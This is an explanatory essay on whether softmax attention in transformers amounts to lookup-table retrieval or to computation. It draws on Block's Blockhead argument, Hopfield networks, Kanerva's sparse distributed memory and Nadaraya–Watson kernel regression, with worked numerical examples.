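# Is softmax attention retrieval or computation?

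## What softmax attention does, and why it is compared to a lookup table

Softmax attention is the central operation in the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all large language models. It scores the similarity between one vector (a list of numbers), called the query, and each of a set of other vectors, called the keys. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of a third group of vectors, called the values, one for each key. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer around this operation to translate between languages.

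The terms "key" and "value" suggest a database. A lookup table stores input-output pairs and returns the output stored for a given input. Attention also pairs keys with values, but it usually returns a mixture of the values that equals none of them. Researchers disagree about whether this mixing makes attention a different kind of process from table lookup. The disagreement matters to philosophers because a lookup table is their standard example of a system that could give intelligent-sounding answers without any intelligence.

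### Tokens, vectors, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model replaces each token with a vector, 512 numbers long in the first transformer, and adds information about the token's position. A series of layers then revises these vectors. Models commonly have 12 to 96 layers, and some have more (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

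Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network applies the same nonlinear function to each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Each part adds its output to the vector it received.

Jurafsky and Martin show why the mixing is useful by comparing "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. A model that processes text from left to right has not yet reached the last word when it processes "it". In their illustration, attention therefore puts high weight on both "chicken" and "road", and the new vector for "it" carries information from each. A table that returned a single entry would force a choice between the two before the last word was available.

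A layer runs several copies of the attention operation in parallel. Each copy, called an attention head, has its own learned matrices; the first transformer had eight heads per layer. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Vaswani and colleagues saw averaging as a drawback because it blurs together information from different positions, and they used several heads to make up for the lost resolution.

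### One head, step by step

Suppose a head is processing the fifth token of a text. It multiplies that token's current vector by a matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors of all five tokens by a second matrix to get five keys, and by a third matrix to get five values. The three matrices are learned in training and stay the same for every text, while the vectors they multiply change with the text.

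The head next takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A larger total counts as a closer match. The head then divides each total by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradients, the signals used to adjust a network during training, almost vanish. If the components of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, a typical score would have a magnitude of about 8, and dividing by √64 reduces it to about 1.

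Softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the weight on item i is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure fits on one line:

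Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here QKᵀ contains the score of every query against every key. A left-to-right model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. Every other token gets some weight, however small. Partly for this reason, the statistician Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, objects to the name "attention", since human attention is selective.

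For example, suppose three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0 (after the division by √d), and their values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 60. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the weighted average of the values is 16.95. This differs from all three values, including the closest match's value of 10. The worst match has only 9% of the weight but supplies almost a third of the total because its value is so large.

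| Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 16.95 |
| 10, 5, 0 (five times larger) | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 10.07 |
| all equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 30 |

With scores five times larger, the output is 10.07, nearly the first value. With equal scores it is 30, the plain mean. Multiplying the scores by five is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 0.2. Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on one item, and raising it spreads the weight out. Training can have the same effect as changing the temperature, because larger numbers in the query and key matrices produce larger scores. One head may therefore behave almost like a lookup while another, using the same formula, takes nearly a plain average.

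### Exact lookup and soft lookup

Many teachers introduce attention by comparing it to a lookup table. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, starts with a database of two entries, in which key 2 has the value 10 and key 5 has the value 20. An exact lookup of 5 returns 20, but an exact lookup of 4 returns nothing because no key equals 4. The chapter then scores each key by its negative squared distance from the query and applies softmax to the scores. For the query 4, the weights are about 0.05 on the first entry and 0.95 on the second, so the output is about 19.5.

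Soft lookup replaces exact lookup so that the model can be trained by gradient descent, which works by making small adjustments and measuring their effect. With exact lookup, a small change in the query either leaves the answer unchanged or makes it jump, so gradient descent gets no useful information about how to adjust the query. Soft lookup makes the answer change smoothly with the query.

Shen (2026), in *Intro to Machine Learning*, uses an English–French dictionary with entries for apple, banana and lemon. An ordinary program returns an error when asked for "orange". Soft lookup instead returns a mixture of the three French entries, with a weight of 0.8 on *citron* and 0.1 on each of the other two. The example shows how attention can respond to a query that has no entry, but not that the response is right. The mixture is a point among the vectors for three other fruits, and whether it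 can usefully stand in for the French word for orange depends on how the vectors are arranged and what later layers do with it.

Attention is a "soft" lookup in two senses. It accepts a query that matches no key exactly, and it returns a mixture of the stored items. Niculae's *Attention & Transformers* compares it with a "hard" lookup by similarity. Both take the dot product of the query with every stored item, but the hard lookup returns the item with the top score, while attention returns the softmax-weighted sum. The hard lookup therefore also handles inexact matches, but it always returns a stored item, which would be 10 in the example above. Lecture slides from Princeton describe attention as "fuzzy lookup", which fits both senses equally well. The argument over whether attention is retrieval is about the mixed result.

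Shalizi traces the terms query, key and value to the associative array, which is what programmers call this kind of dictionary. But he finds it more illuminating to treat attention as a form of kernel regression, a statistical method from the 1960s that averages known outputs, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one.

### Block's machine

Long before transformers existed, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) used a lookup table to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that looks up its replies and has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence. Later writers named the machine Blockhead.

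The machine stores conversations. Block considers every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of such strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of typable words. He imagines a large and clever team recording on tape all the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party always makes sense. To give the replies a consistent character, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

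The machine then answers by searching the recorded strings. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, which avoids much duplication and is, he says, no more intelligent.

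Such a machine would pass an hour-long conversation test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which is no evidence that the man can play, even if the games are brilliant.

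Block denies that, on this reasoning, any program's intelligence would belong to its programmers. If engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. He adds in a note that the tape machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not really because its intelligence is borrowed. A machine with the same tapes, produced by a cosmic accident with no programmers, would be equally unintelligent. It would lack a certain "richness" of information processing, which Block thinks may involve applying abstract principles, though he admits he cannot say much more about it.

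Another objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block supposes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a conversation of a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a merely possible counterexample is enough. That works for his argument, but the size of the list still matters for real systems. Shalizi estimated that the language models of 2023 stored roughly 10⁹ to 10¹¹ numbers. Even a model thousands of times larger could not hold Block's list.

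Millière and Buckner nevertheless proposed in 2024 that philosophers treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis about language models, the explanation to assume until evidence rules it out. They had reason to take it seriously, because neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples. Their later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), concludes that language models are not literally Blockheads. The models repeat some training passages word for word, but they also produce text that is absent from their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. The survey also describes a more careful sceptical position, on which the models succeed by interpolating between memorised examples. Whether attention's blending supports that position depends on what is being blended.

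### Three things that could be the table

A head averages values that the model computes from the current text during the run. In the self-attention of a transformer, as Vaswani and colleagues describe it, queries, keys and values all come from the output of the previous layer, so from the second layer upwards they already contain the results of earlier mixing. According to lecture slides from UMass, a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, in memory called the KV cache. Dive into Deep Learning calculates its size for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 heads per layer, as about 1.6 million numbers in each layer for a text of 1,024 tokens.

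The entries in this store come from the interrogator's own words, whereas Block's programmers finish the tapes before the interrogator types anything, and the interrogator adds nothing to them. Block thought this difference was important. The entries in attention are also vectors that later layers work on, while Block's are finished replies.

A table that a model builds as it runs can still be a true lookup table. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves that a single transformer block, with several attention heads and a feed-forward layer, can build one for copying text. At each position, the block makes a key from the few preceding tokens and a value from the token itself. It makes a query from the most recent tokens. If "the red fox" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "the red" again, the query matches the key stored with "fox", so "fox" is the token to copy. The proof shows what suitable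 weights could do but doesn't establish whether training produces them.

The table could also be the model's fixed weights, which are the numbers in its matrices, set during training and unchanged from one text to the next. Anything the model supplies that is not in the current text must come from these weights. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of recall using English idioms, because a model can usually finish an idiom only if it has memorised it. It compares how models behave on memorised and non-memorised inputs, and its results suggest that the early layers store and retrieve the memorised phrases. The UMass slides also cite a paper that interprets the feed-forward layer as a memory with its own keys and values. Under that interpretation, these keys and values are part of the fixed weights, unlike the ones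 attention uses.

When sceptics say that models interpolate between memorised examples, they mean the training examples, which can run to trillions of tokens. A plain transformer cannot consult these. As Shalizi notes, nobody keeps the training data for comparison when the model runs, and the weights take up far less memory than the text would. The examples remain only through their effect on the weights, which in some cases is enough to reproduce a passage exactly.

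In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) gave a transformer a literal store of past text. The model searched a memory of keys and values from earlier inputs for the entries nearest to the current query. Predictions kept improving as they enlarged the memory, up to 262,000 tokens. Training does not adjust the contents of this memory, and the search selects only a few near neighbours, whereas ordinary attention gives weight to every token in its context. However, the memory holds recent inputs, not the training set.

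An argument goes wrong if it switches from one of these stores to another without saying so. The formula defines a head's output as an average of the values of the current text, but it does not follow that the model averages its training examples. That claim needs separate evidence.

### The question and its terms

When an attention head returns a weighted average of values that equals none of them, is it retrieving an entry from a table or computing something the table does not contain?

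Retrieval, in the plain sense, is finding a stored item and returning it. Any lookup is also a computation in the broad sense that a machine carries it out by following rules, and Block's machine computes in that sense every time it compares two strings. To contrast with retrieval, computation has to mean something narrower, which is combining or transforming items into a result that doesn't have to be in the store. By these definitions, the output 10 from a hard lookup is retrieved and the output 16.95 is computed. This settles very little, because someone who thinks of attention as lookup can reply that the definition of retrieval is too strict, and that a blend of entries is still no more than what was in the table. Calling the average a computation also wouldn't show that it has the richness Block was looking for.

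The weighted average in a single head always falls in the convex hull of that head's values. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. For the values 10, 20 and 60, it is every number from 10 to 60. For three points in a plane, not all on one line, it is the triangle they form, including the inside. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with the values (1, 3), (0, 0) and (4, 1) and the same weights as before, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is about (1.0, 2.1), which lies inside the triangle.

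Interpolation is answering for a case that lies among the known cases, and extrapolation is answering for one outside them. Writers disagree about what "among" means. Some mean inside the convex hull of the known inputs. Millière and Buckner, in their 2026 survey, count a case as interpolation if it is similar enough to the training examples, by some suitable measure, and as extrapolation if the training data give it little or no support. A new input can be close to a training example and still lie outside the convex hull of the training examples.

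Both definitions concern the model's training inputs. An attention head's output, however, stays within the hull of the values that the model computes from the current text. The output can therefore be inside that hull even when the text as a whole is unlike anything in the training data.

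## The view that attention is retrieval from an associative memory

An associative memory finds items by their content, returning the stored item most like a partial or noisy cue. The retrieval view holds that attention is such a memory, with the query as the cue, and that blending makes what it returns slightly inaccurate. The main evidence is a mathematical identity between attention and one type of associative memory, and proofs that the inaccuracy is often tiny. The history of attention also supports this view.

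### From choosing an entry to blending entries

An early relative of attention did pick single entries. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) describes a question-answering system that stores each sentence of a story in its own slot. To answer "Where is the milk now?", the system scores every sentence against the question and selects the top one, "Joe left the milk". It then searches again using both the question and that sentence, and selects "Joe travelled to the office". A final component ranks the words in its vocabulary and outputs the top one, "office".

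Picking the top score passes no gradient back to the earlier parts of the system, so Weston and colleagues trained their system with labels showing which sentences supported each answer. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) replaced the hard choice with softmax weights, which allowed training on questions and answers alone. On 20 types of simple question, with 1,000 training problems per type, one of its best models got 12.6% of answers wrong, against 6.7% for the older system trained with labels. With 10,000 problems per type, the error rates were 4.2% and 3.2%. A version that kept the hard choice but was trained without the labels did clearly worse than the softmax models.

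Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, had a similar reason for blending. They gave a neural network an external memory and made its reads "blurry" so that gradient descent could train every part. A number called the key strength lets the network sharpen a read until it falls almost entirely on one location. The alternative is to train a hard choice by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to rewards, but Chandar, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Memory Networks*, point out that this is difficult.

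So softmax began in these systems as a trainable substitute for a choice, and a system that had learned the right choices from labels still did slightly better. This fits the retrieval view well, but it doesn't settle what attention does now, because training may produce uses for blending that its designers didn't intend.

### Hopfield networks

The best-known associative memory is a network that John Hopfield described in 1982. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) explains that the network has N units, each set to +1 or −1, and that a memory is one pattern of settings for all of them. Two units that agree in most of the stored patterns get a positive connection, and two that mostly disagree get a negative one. These connections define an energy, a number that is low when the network's state closely matches a stored pattern. The network changes one unit at a time, only when the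 change lowers the energy, and stops when no single change would lower it further.

In one simulation, Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in a network of 400 units, flipped 28% of the units in one pattern, and used the result as a cue. The network restored the original pattern exactly. It recalls a memory by moving downhill from the cue to the memory, without searching a list of entries.

The original design can store only about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or 55 patterns for 400 units. Its energy also has low points that match no stored pattern, which physicists call spurious states. For example, if each unit takes the majority value from three stored patterns, the resulting mixture agrees with each pattern on about three quarters of the units, and the network can settle in it.

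Later designs raised the capacity by changing how much a match lowers the energy. In the original, many weak matches can together outweigh one strong match. If the effect of a match grows exponentially with its strength, the strongest match dominates, and the number of patterns the network can hold grows exponentially with its size.

### The update rule and its identity with attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, extended the exponential design from units with two settings to vectors of ordinary numbers. Let x₁ to x_N be the stored patterns, which form the columns of a matrix X. Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be the current state, which starts out as the cue. The energy is

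E(ξ) = −(1/β) log[exp(β x₁·ξ) + … + exp(β x_N·ξ)] + ½ ξ·ξ + a constant.

The number β is the inverse of the temperature, so a high β concentrates the weights. The first term falls as the state comes to match a stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The update rule is

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ).

Here Xᵀξ is the list of dot products between the state and each pattern, so the new state is a softmax-weighted average of the patterns.

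This average never has a higher energy than the state it replaces. The first term of the energy curves downward, and the second curves upward. Replacing the first term with its tangent line at the current state (in many dimensions, a flat surface) gives a new function that equals the energy at that state and is at least as high everywhere else. The softmax-weighted average is the lowest point of this new function, so the energy there cannot be higher than at the current state.

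To get from this rule to attention, Ramsauer and colleagues take the keys as the stored patterns and the query as the state. Setting β to 1/√d gives the usual attention weights, but the output is still a weighted average of keys. They then multiply this average by another matrix, which gives the same result as multiplying each key by that matrix and then averaging. The output is now a weighted average of values, each of which is a transformed key. In a real transformer, the value comes straight from the token's vector through its own matrix, so the last step is to drop the requirement that values be transformed keys.

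That step weakens the identity. A key usually has far fewer numbers than the token's vector, so the value can carry information that the key lacks. Dehghani regards the identity as exact when keys and values are the same vectors. When they differ, the output "remains a softmax memory lookup", but it is not necessarily a step down this energy function. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a 2026 review, also accepts the mathematics but classes the comparison with memory in the brain's cortex as a functional analogy.

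### How close one update comes to a stored pattern

The retrieval view depends on the output being close to a stored item. How close it comes depends on how well that item stands apart from the others. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of pattern i as

Δᵢ = xᵢ·xᵢ − (the largest xᵢ·xⱼ for any other pattern j).

Suppose the cue is exactly xᵢ. Its score is then at least Δᵢ higher than any other score, before the multiplication by β. Softmax weights depend exponentially on scores, so each other pattern gets at most exp(−βΔᵢ) times the weight of pattern i. There are N − 1 other patterns, so together they get at most (N − 1) exp(−βΔᵢ). If no pattern is longer than M, no two patterns are more than 2M apart, and the output misses xᵢ by at most

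2M(N − 1) exp(−βΔᵢ).

A noisy cue at distance r from the pattern can reduce the lead by up to 2Mr, so Δᵢ − 2Mr replaces Δᵢ in the exponent. Ramsauer and colleagues prove essentially this bound. With 1,000 patterns, a perfect cue leaves at most 4.5% of the weight on the other patterns when βΔᵢ = 10, and at most 0.0002% when βΔᵢ = 20.

By the same reasoning, attention becomes hard lookup as the temperature approaches zero, as long as a single item has the top score. Defenders of the retrieval view can therefore describe attention as a lookup with adjustable precision.

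How precisely attention retrieves a stored pattern depends on how well separated that pattern is from the others. *Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification* (Widrich, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) gives a threshold above which a pattern counts as well separated. For 1,000 patterns of squared length 64 and β = 1, the threshold is about 19. Random 64-dimensional vectors of that length usually have separations above 30. But a head with 64-dimensional keys uses β = 1/8, which raises the threshold to about 133, and patterns of that length can have a separation of at most 128. Training can make up for this by lengthening the queries and keys, so whether a head retrieves single items depends on what it has learned.

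### What exponential capacity means

Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if it has a region around it, overlapping no other pattern's region, from which every starting point leads to the same final state. For random patterns of equal length in d dimensions, they prove that with probability 1 − p the network can store at least

√p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns. The number c depends on β and on the length of the patterns, and when it stays above 1 the bound grows exponentially with d.

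The paper's two worked examples use p = 0.001. The formula guarantees storage of only about 7 patterns with d = 20 and c = 3.15, and about 11 with d = 75 and c = 1.37. Keeping the settings of the second example but raising d to 200 gives about 80,000. These are lower bounds, and the real capacity may be much higher.

Capacity in this sense is the ability to tell patterns apart. It involves no compression, because the network holds every pattern in full in the matrix X, just as a transformer holds every key. Widrich and colleagues needed this ability to classify people's immune status from hundreds of thousands of receptor sequences, of which as few as 0.01% might be relevant. Dehghani adds that the theorem does not cover arbitrary memories, because patterns that are too similar can merge.

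### Final states that are averages

Repeated updates bring the energy to that of a fixed point, a state that another update would leave unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues describe three kinds of fixed point. A well-separated pattern has a fixed point close to it. A group of patterns that resemble each other and differ from the rest has one near the group's average, which the researchers call a metastable state. If no pattern stands out, there is a single fixed point near the average of all the patterns.

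A small example produces all three. Suppose the store holds five points on a circle of radius 1. One lies 15 degrees north of due east, one lies 15 degrees south of due east, and the other three lie at north, west and south. The cue is (0.8, 0.6), to the north-east.

| β | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.97, 0.26) | (0.97, 0.26), the nearest stored point |
| 10 | (0.93, 0.26) | (0.97, 0), midway between the eastern pair |
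| 0.1 | (0.23, 0.03) | (0.20, 0), near the average of all five |

Ramsauer and colleagues write that a query can retrieve the most similar pattern "or an average over similar patterns". Their stricter formal definition requires the output to be close to the fixed point belonging to one stored pattern. The midpoint of the eastern pair does not meet this definition because it belongs to neither point.

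Returning the average of a cluster is still arguably retrieval. The cue determines which cluster the network finds, so the search by content has worked, and the result resembles every member of that cluster. One could say that the network has retrieved a category instead of an individual. This argument doesn't apply to the average of everything, which is the same for every cue, so the search has found nothing. Similarly, a database user who asked for the mean of a column would not call that looking up an entry. The retrieval view is easier to defend if this case counts as a failed search.

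Older work on Hopfield networks classes mixtures of memories as spurious, so even the average of a cluster would not count as a retrieved memory. Whether attention counts as retrieval depends heavily on this classification, because Ramsauer and colleagues found that the heads of BERT, a language model from 2018, were mostly in metastable states, which are averages of this kind.

### Sparse distributed memory

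In 1988 Pentti Kanerva published an associative memory designed to blend the items it stores. Each item in his sparse distributed memory has an address and a pointer, both strings of n bits. The pointer can be a copy of the address or the address of something else. To memorise the alphabet, for example, the memory pairs the address of "a" with a pointer to "b".

The memory consists of many artificial neurons with fixed random addresses. To store an item, it adds the item's pointer to every neuron whose address differs from the item's address in at most r bits. To answer a query, it sums the contents of all neurons whose addresses are within r bits of the query and takes a majority vote on each bit. An item whose address is near the query is stored in many of these neurons, so it counts for more in the vote.

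Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, worked out how quickly an item's influence falls with its distance from the query. The influence depends on the overlap between a region around the query and a region around the item's address. For nearby items, this overlap shrinks roughly exponentially with distance, as softmax weights do. Attention therefore approximates Kanerva's read operation, provided that all vectors have length 1 and β matches the rate at which the overlap shrinks. The approximation fails for distant items, whose overlap is exactly zero but whose softmax weight is very small and nonzero.

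This gives the retrieval view an example of a memory that is normally read by averaging. The memory's addresses and pointers were separate from the start, so attention's separate keys and values also look natural.

Bricken and Pehlevan then looked at trained models. If attention works like Kanerva's memory, its β should be one at which that memory performs well. For n = 64, they calculated that the best radius is 5 bits for storing as many items as possible, 11 for the clearest signal and 15 for tolerating noisy queries. Each radius corresponds to a value of β. They compared these values with the β learned directly by translation models that scale queries and keys to length 1. The learned values, from 10 to 25, fell between the reference values. GPT-2 has no learned β, so they inferred one from the size of its dot products. These results were more approximate but largely agreed.

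This gives the retrieval view modest support. The reference values assume random patterns, but trained keys aren't random, and Bricken and Pehlevan call the values a weak guide. A suitable β shows that the weights fall off at a rate that would suit a memory, but not that a head's output serves as a recalled item.

They also found that many values in GPT-2 get very little weight but are so long that they dominate the weighted sum. This fits poorly with the retrieval view, because most of the output then comes from poor matches instead of a slightly blurred best match. When they trained a GPT-2 model with all values scaled to the same length, its performance did not change, which suggests that the model does not depend on these long values.

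### One update and separate values

A Hopfield network normally repeats its update until it settles, whereas a transformer applies each attention layer once and passes the result to a layer with different matrices. As Dehghani points out, a transformer does not usually run a single energy function to equilibrium. Its output therefore need not be a stored pattern, or any fixed point.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update lands very close to the fixed point when patterns are well separated, which is a good defense of the retrieval view in that case. The defense does not extend to clusters. In the five-point example with β = 10, the first update lands near one stored point, while the fixed point is the midpoint of the pair.

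Another possible reply is that successive layers supply the missing updates. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats attention and feed-forward layers as steps that lower a suitably defined energy. But if the energy changes from layer to layer, these steps need not lead to anything an earlier layer stored.

Separate values cause less trouble. A phone book returns a number that looks nothing like the name, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues already gave each sentence one vector for matching and another for output. The error bound also carries over. If one key takes nearly all the weight, the output is nearly that key's value, and the bound changes only in that the length of the longest value replaces M outside the exponential. The repeated update no longer carries over, because the head generally can't use a value as its next query.

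Another difficulty, raised by Bricken and Pehlevan, is that Kanerva's memory is given its addresses and pointers, while a transformer has to compute its own keys and values above the first layer. A defender of the retrieval view can answer that attention still performs a lookup, however the entries were produced. That is a fair defence of the view as an account of attention alone, but it doesn't explain how the entries are produced.

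### Useful outputs that were never stored

Averaging can also recover something that was never stored. Suppose a memory stores 01111, 10111 and 11011, which are three damaged copies of the string 11111. A majority vote on each bit gives 11111, which matches none of the copies. A defender of the retrieval view would say that the memory has recalled the original and removed the noise, while a critic would say that it has inferred the original from the copies. Under the plain definition of retrieval, the critic is right, because 11111 was not an entry in the table.

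*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) tested a single attention layer on a task of this kind. The layer was given 500 clean vectors of 16 numbers each, plus one more vector from the same source with random noise added. It had to estimate the clean version of the noisy vector, which was not one of the 500 examples. The source differed from prompt to prompt. It was a random flat subspace in one task, a sphere in another, and a set of clusters in a third.

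After training, the layer's error was close to the lowest possible in all three tasks. Its matrices were nearly multiples of the identity matrix, so it compared the vectors almost unchanged and averaged them. Smart and colleagues show that this amounts to one step of gradient descent on a Hopfield energy, with the clean vectors as the memories and the noisy vector as the cue. This single step gave a better estimate than returning one of the clean vectors would have. Repeating the update could make the estimate worse, because the state could drift to a minimum that no longer depended on the cue.

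The average does well because Smart and colleagues scored the answers by squared error. The best estimate under that measure is the average of all the possible originals, each weighted by its probability given the noisy vector. If the vectors all have the same length and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², softmax attention with β = 1/σ² approaches this estimate as the number of examples grows. A hard lookup would be less accurate on this task.

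A defender of the retrieval view can reply that Smart and colleagues chose tasks that one layer could solve, and that a different score would favour a different answer. If each cluster in the third task shrank to a point, the examples would include exact copies of the right answer. A system scored on how often it returns exactly the right vector should then pick the most probable one, while a system scored on squared error should still blend them. Smart and colleagues still call the trained layer an associative memory, but one that goes "beyond the standard retrieval paradigm". They keep the mathematics of Hopfield networks but give up the claim that the output is a stored item.

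## The view that attention is kernel regression

Kernel regression estimates a function at an unmeasured point by averaging the measurements at other points, giving more weight to points that are more similar to the new one. Statisticians were using it half a century before the first transformer. If attention is kernel regression, the keys are the measured points, the values are the measurements, and the query is the new point. The output is then an estimate, which need not equal any of the measurements.

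Tsai, Bai and colleagues described attention as kernel regression in *Transformer Dissection* (2019), two years after the first transformer. Shalizi reached the same conclusion independently in 2023, and has since credited their paper with what seems to be the first published statement of it. His derivation starts from nearest neighbours.

### From nearest neighbours to a weighted average

Suppose the inputs x₁ to xₙ have known outputs y₁ to yₙ, and the task is to guess the output for a new input x. The simplest method is hard lookup by similarity, which finds the known input nearest to x and returns its stored output. The k-nearest-neighbours method averages the outputs of the k closest inputs. It uses more of the data, but gives the closest input no more weight than the k-th closest.

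In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed weighting every case by its similarity to the new input. A function called a kernel, K(x, xᵢ), measures the similarity. It is never negative, and it is largest when the two inputs are the same. The estimate is

[K(x, x₁) y₁ + … + K(x, xₙ) yₙ] / [K(x, x₁) + … + K(x, xₙ)].

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²),

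where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The number h, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, get the same formula by fitting a constant. They look for the single number c that comes closest to the known outputs, with the squared error on case i counted in proportion to K(x, xᵢ). The best c is the weighted average above. The estimator therefore treats the function as flat in the neighbourhood of x. (Fitting a sloping line there instead gives a costlier kind of attention.)

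For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on the curve y = x². At x = 1.5 the true value is 2.25. The known inputs 0, 1 and 2 are at distances 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 from this point.

| Method | Weights on the three points | Estimate at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | all on the second or the third (a tie) | 1 or 4 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian kernel, h = 0.5 | 0.01, 0.495, 0.495 | 2.48 |
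| Gaussian kernel, h = 2 | 0.28, 0.36, 0.36 | 1.80 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 |

The narrow kernel gives the distant point at 0 almost no weight, while the wide one gives it enough to lower the estimate. Neither estimate equals a stored output, and both are closer to the true value than either output that a single nearest neighbour could return.

### Choosing the bandwidth

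The narrow kernel does better here because the three outputs are exact. Suppose instead that each contains an independent random error with variance 1. Bias and variance can now both make an estimate wrong. The bias is the gap between the true value and the estimate's average over many repetitions of the measurements. The variance is how much the estimate would scatter over those repetitions, and here it equals the sum of the squared weights.

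The narrow kernel (h = 0.5) has a bias of 0.23 and a variance of 0.49, while the wide kernel (h = 2) has a bias of −0.45 and a variance of 0.34. The expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is about 0.54 for both. Smaller errors in the data would favor the narrow kernel, and larger errors would favor the wide one.

On the retrieval view, spreading the weight over several items makes the result less precise, but on the kernel regression view it can make the result more accurate if the data are noisy or the function changes slowly. The right amount of spreading depends on facts about the problem that are not in any single entry.

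A transformer can learn those facts in training. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that training a softmax attention layer on a family of regression tasks reduces to learning the bandwidth that suits the family. Linear attention, which uses the dot products as weights, has no bandwidth to learn, because multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change their relative sizes. The denoising layer that Smart and colleagues trained also fits this account, since its ideal bandwidth is the standard deviation of the noise.

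### When softmax attention is a Gaussian kernel

Attention scores a key by its dot product with the query, and a Gaussian kernel scores it by distance. The two are related by

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k.

Putting this into the Gaussian kernel splits it into three factors:

exp(−‖q‖²/2h²) × exp(−‖k‖²/2h²) × exp(q·k/h²).

The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels when the estimator divides by the sum of the weights. If all the keys have the same length, the second factor cancels as well. The remaining factor, exp(q·k/h²), then gives exactly the softmax weights at temperature h².

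The bandwidth is therefore the square root of the temperature, as Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*. The usual division by √d corresponds to a bandwidth of d^(1/4), or about 2.8 for vectors of 64 numbers. For queries and keys of length 1, which are never more than 2 apart, that would be so wide that the best possible match would get only 1.28 times the weight of the worst. But the translation models that Bricken and Pehlevan examined, which scale queries and keys to length 1, had learned values of β equivalent to much narrower bandwidths, between 0.2 and 0.32.

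In ordinary transformers, keys can have different lengths. Softmax attention gives each key an extra factor of exp(‖k‖²/2h²) compared with the Gaussian kernel, so longer keys get more weight whatever the query is. Suppose h = 1, the query is (1, 0), and the keys are (1, 0) and (2, 1). The first key matches the query exactly, but its dot product with the query is only 1, while the second key's is 2. Attention therefore gives the first key 27% of the weight and the second 73%, whereas a Gaussian kernel would reverse these shares.

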